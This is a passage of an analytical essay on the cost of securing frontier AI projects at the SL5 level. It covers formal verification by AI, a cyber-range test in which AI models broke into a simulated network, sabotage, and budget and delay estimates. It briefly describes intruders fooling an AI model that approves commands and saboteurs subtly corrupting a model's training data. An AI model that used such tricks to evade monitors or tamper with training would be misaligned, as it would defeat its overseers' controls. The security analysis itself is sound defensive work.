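The best evidence that AI lowers the cost of protection comes from formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has some property. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written computer-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to repair the software first. Human experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

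This matters for SL5 because RAND's benchmark for research secrets at that level includes formally verified systems software. But the proofs cover much less than seL4's did. Some show only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size. Nevo notes that a leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code, so 123 libraries are a small start. Formal verification also wouldn't stop an employee from photographing a screen.

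Attackers also have AI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The models ran without their usual safeguards, faced no active defenders, and started with extra access because of a setup mistake, all of which made the test easier. A real SL5 network would also have an air gap and people watching it. Still, the $168 run cost less than the budget of RAND's amateur attacker, and an SL4 attacker with $10 million could pay for almost 60,000 such runs. RAND set its budgets in 2024, assuming that skilled people would do most of the work. A company that plans its security around those budgets today may greatly underestimate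 what an attacker can do.

Cheaper defence helps only if defence improves faster than attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) argues that finding a flaw has value only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, and that attackers adapt to defenders. The study looks at Project Glasswing, which gave a group of mostly American firms access to a frontier model. The provider's terms excluded firms controlled from China and Russia. Such a head start favours defenders as long as attackers lack an equally good model, and it would end at once if a state stole the weights.

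AI guards also give attackers a new target. An intruder who learned how to fool the model that approves commands could use the same trick wherever the company used that model. The SL5 draft treats such deceptive inputs as malicious code but says that current methods can't reliably detect them.

AI will probably reduce the cost of reviewing code and monitoring networks the most. It can do much less to shorten the years needed for buildings and chips. It also can't give researchers the ideas they would have picked up in casual conversation with colleagues in other compartments, unless the company lets a model read the secrets of both compartments, which would make the model itself a way for secrets to leak.

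### Sabotage and physical attack

To prevent sabotage as well as theft, a project has to keep out harmful data and faulty parts, and keep its computers running. The SL5 draft therefore lets a company choose which SCIF rules to apply, depending on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

Screening incoming data is the weak point. The Task Force says the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". A company can pay for staging areas and reviewers, but no reliable detector is for sale yet. Thiergart warned that a saboteur might damage a model's training so slightly that the project would waste computing for a long time before anyone noticed. She also thought that a rival would have the most reason to try this when the race was close, and that a project hit then might never catch up.

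Dean's scenario gives figures for such attacks. By December 2027 the American project's sabotage slows its Chinese rival by 40%, even though the Chinese have moved their researchers to an isolated, air-gapped site. Chinese sabotage slows the American project by only 5%, because China's AI is worse at hacking. These figures are guesses for a story, based partly on a poll of about ten people, and they are not entirely consistent. A footnote implies that the American project loses 10% in August 2027, but the table gives 3%. The figures also describe the damage done by attackers, so they can't be used to estimate how much security itself slows research.

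They can still show when hardening is worthwhile. Suppose sabotage would reduce an unprotected project's output by 40%, and protection would cut that loss to 5%. If the protection takes 5.7% of a fixed budget, the project still produces more with it than without it, as long as security rules slow the work by less than about 33%. If sabotage would reduce output by only 5% without protection, the protection isn't worth buying for that purpose, because its price alone exceeds the loss.

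Protection against physical attack would require separate spending. An air gap can't stop someone from bombing a data centre or cutting its power, and the draft's building rules are aimed at intruders and eavesdroppers. The government would have to provide defence against a foreign military, as it does for nuclear reactors, and the cost would not appear in the company's accounts.

The company could still make its operations easier to restore. If computing takes $30 billion of a $50 billion annual budget, keeping a tenth of that computing in reserve at another site would cost about $3 billion a year. The reserve would also need its own guards and secure buildings, which would make protection against theft more expensive than if everything valuable were in one place.

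Some strategists would rather leave AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim, through anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper describes such sabotage as relatively easy, which implies that protecting a project well enough to escape the threat would be hard and expensive.

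The argument weakens if hardening becomes affordable. A state could bury its computers or spread them out, and a rival that saw the construction might strike before it was finished. Hardening could then provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, and no security budget includes that risk. Protection against theft is less provocative, because guarding a data centre's weights very closely can leave it just as easy to bomb.

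### A $50 billion project

Suppose a frontier AI project spends $50 billion a year, which is less than OpenAI was spending in mid-2026. The three security lines for the American nuclear weapons complex total $2.83 billion in the FY2027 budget request. If the project spent the same amount, its direct security costs would be 5.7% of its spending. Excluding the ordinary information technology in those lines would lower the figure to about $2.3 billion, or 4.7%.

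This assumes that protection costs the same whatever the project's size, which is less true of computer security than of fences. If the cost grew in proportion to the budget, the AI project would spend the same 10.3% on protection as the weapons complex does, or about $5.2 billion. The comparison is also imperfect because an AI project has no warheads to move around the country in armoured trailers, but would need far more protection for its computers. The weapons complex's guards also prepare for terrorists rather than a foreign state.

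The next table uses the 5.7% and the usual delay formula for a project that would otherwise last 24 months, with slowdowns from 5% to 40%.

| Slowdown | Length on a fixed budget (months) | Delay | Length if the budget grows to pay for protection (months) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.8 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 4.3 | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 31.8 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 42.4 | 18.4 | 40.0 | 16.0 |

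Delay is expensive because the project keeps paying for its staff and computers. At $50 billion a year, each extra month costs about $4.2 billion. With a growing budget, a 20% slowdown adds six months and $25 billion. The protection itself costs about $7 billion over the full 30 months. The delay and the protection cost roughly the same only when the slowdown is about 5%.

Spending much more on security can therefore make sense if the money makes the rules less burdensome, for example by paying for faster approvals or more desks in secure areas. If doubling the protection budget reduced the slowdown from 20% to 15%, the project would finish almost two months sooner and cost slightly less overall.

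New buildings would lengthen the project only modestly. Suppose secure facilities cost $30 billion, within Nevo's "tens of billions", spread over five years. If a fifth of that pays for security and the rest for things the project would have bought anyway, the direct share rises by 2.4 percentage points. On a fixed budget with a 20% slowdown, the project would take 32.6 months instead of 31.8. If the whole $30 billion counts as security, it would take 36.4 months, which is less than with a 40% slowdown and no new buildings.

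A company that is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival could stay ahead despite some of these delays, but not all. On a fixed budget, a slowdown of about 29% would erase its lead, and Leo Szilard's complaint about the Manhattan Project implies a slowdown of that size. If the rival had to meet the same standard, it would slow down too, and the company could keep its lead.
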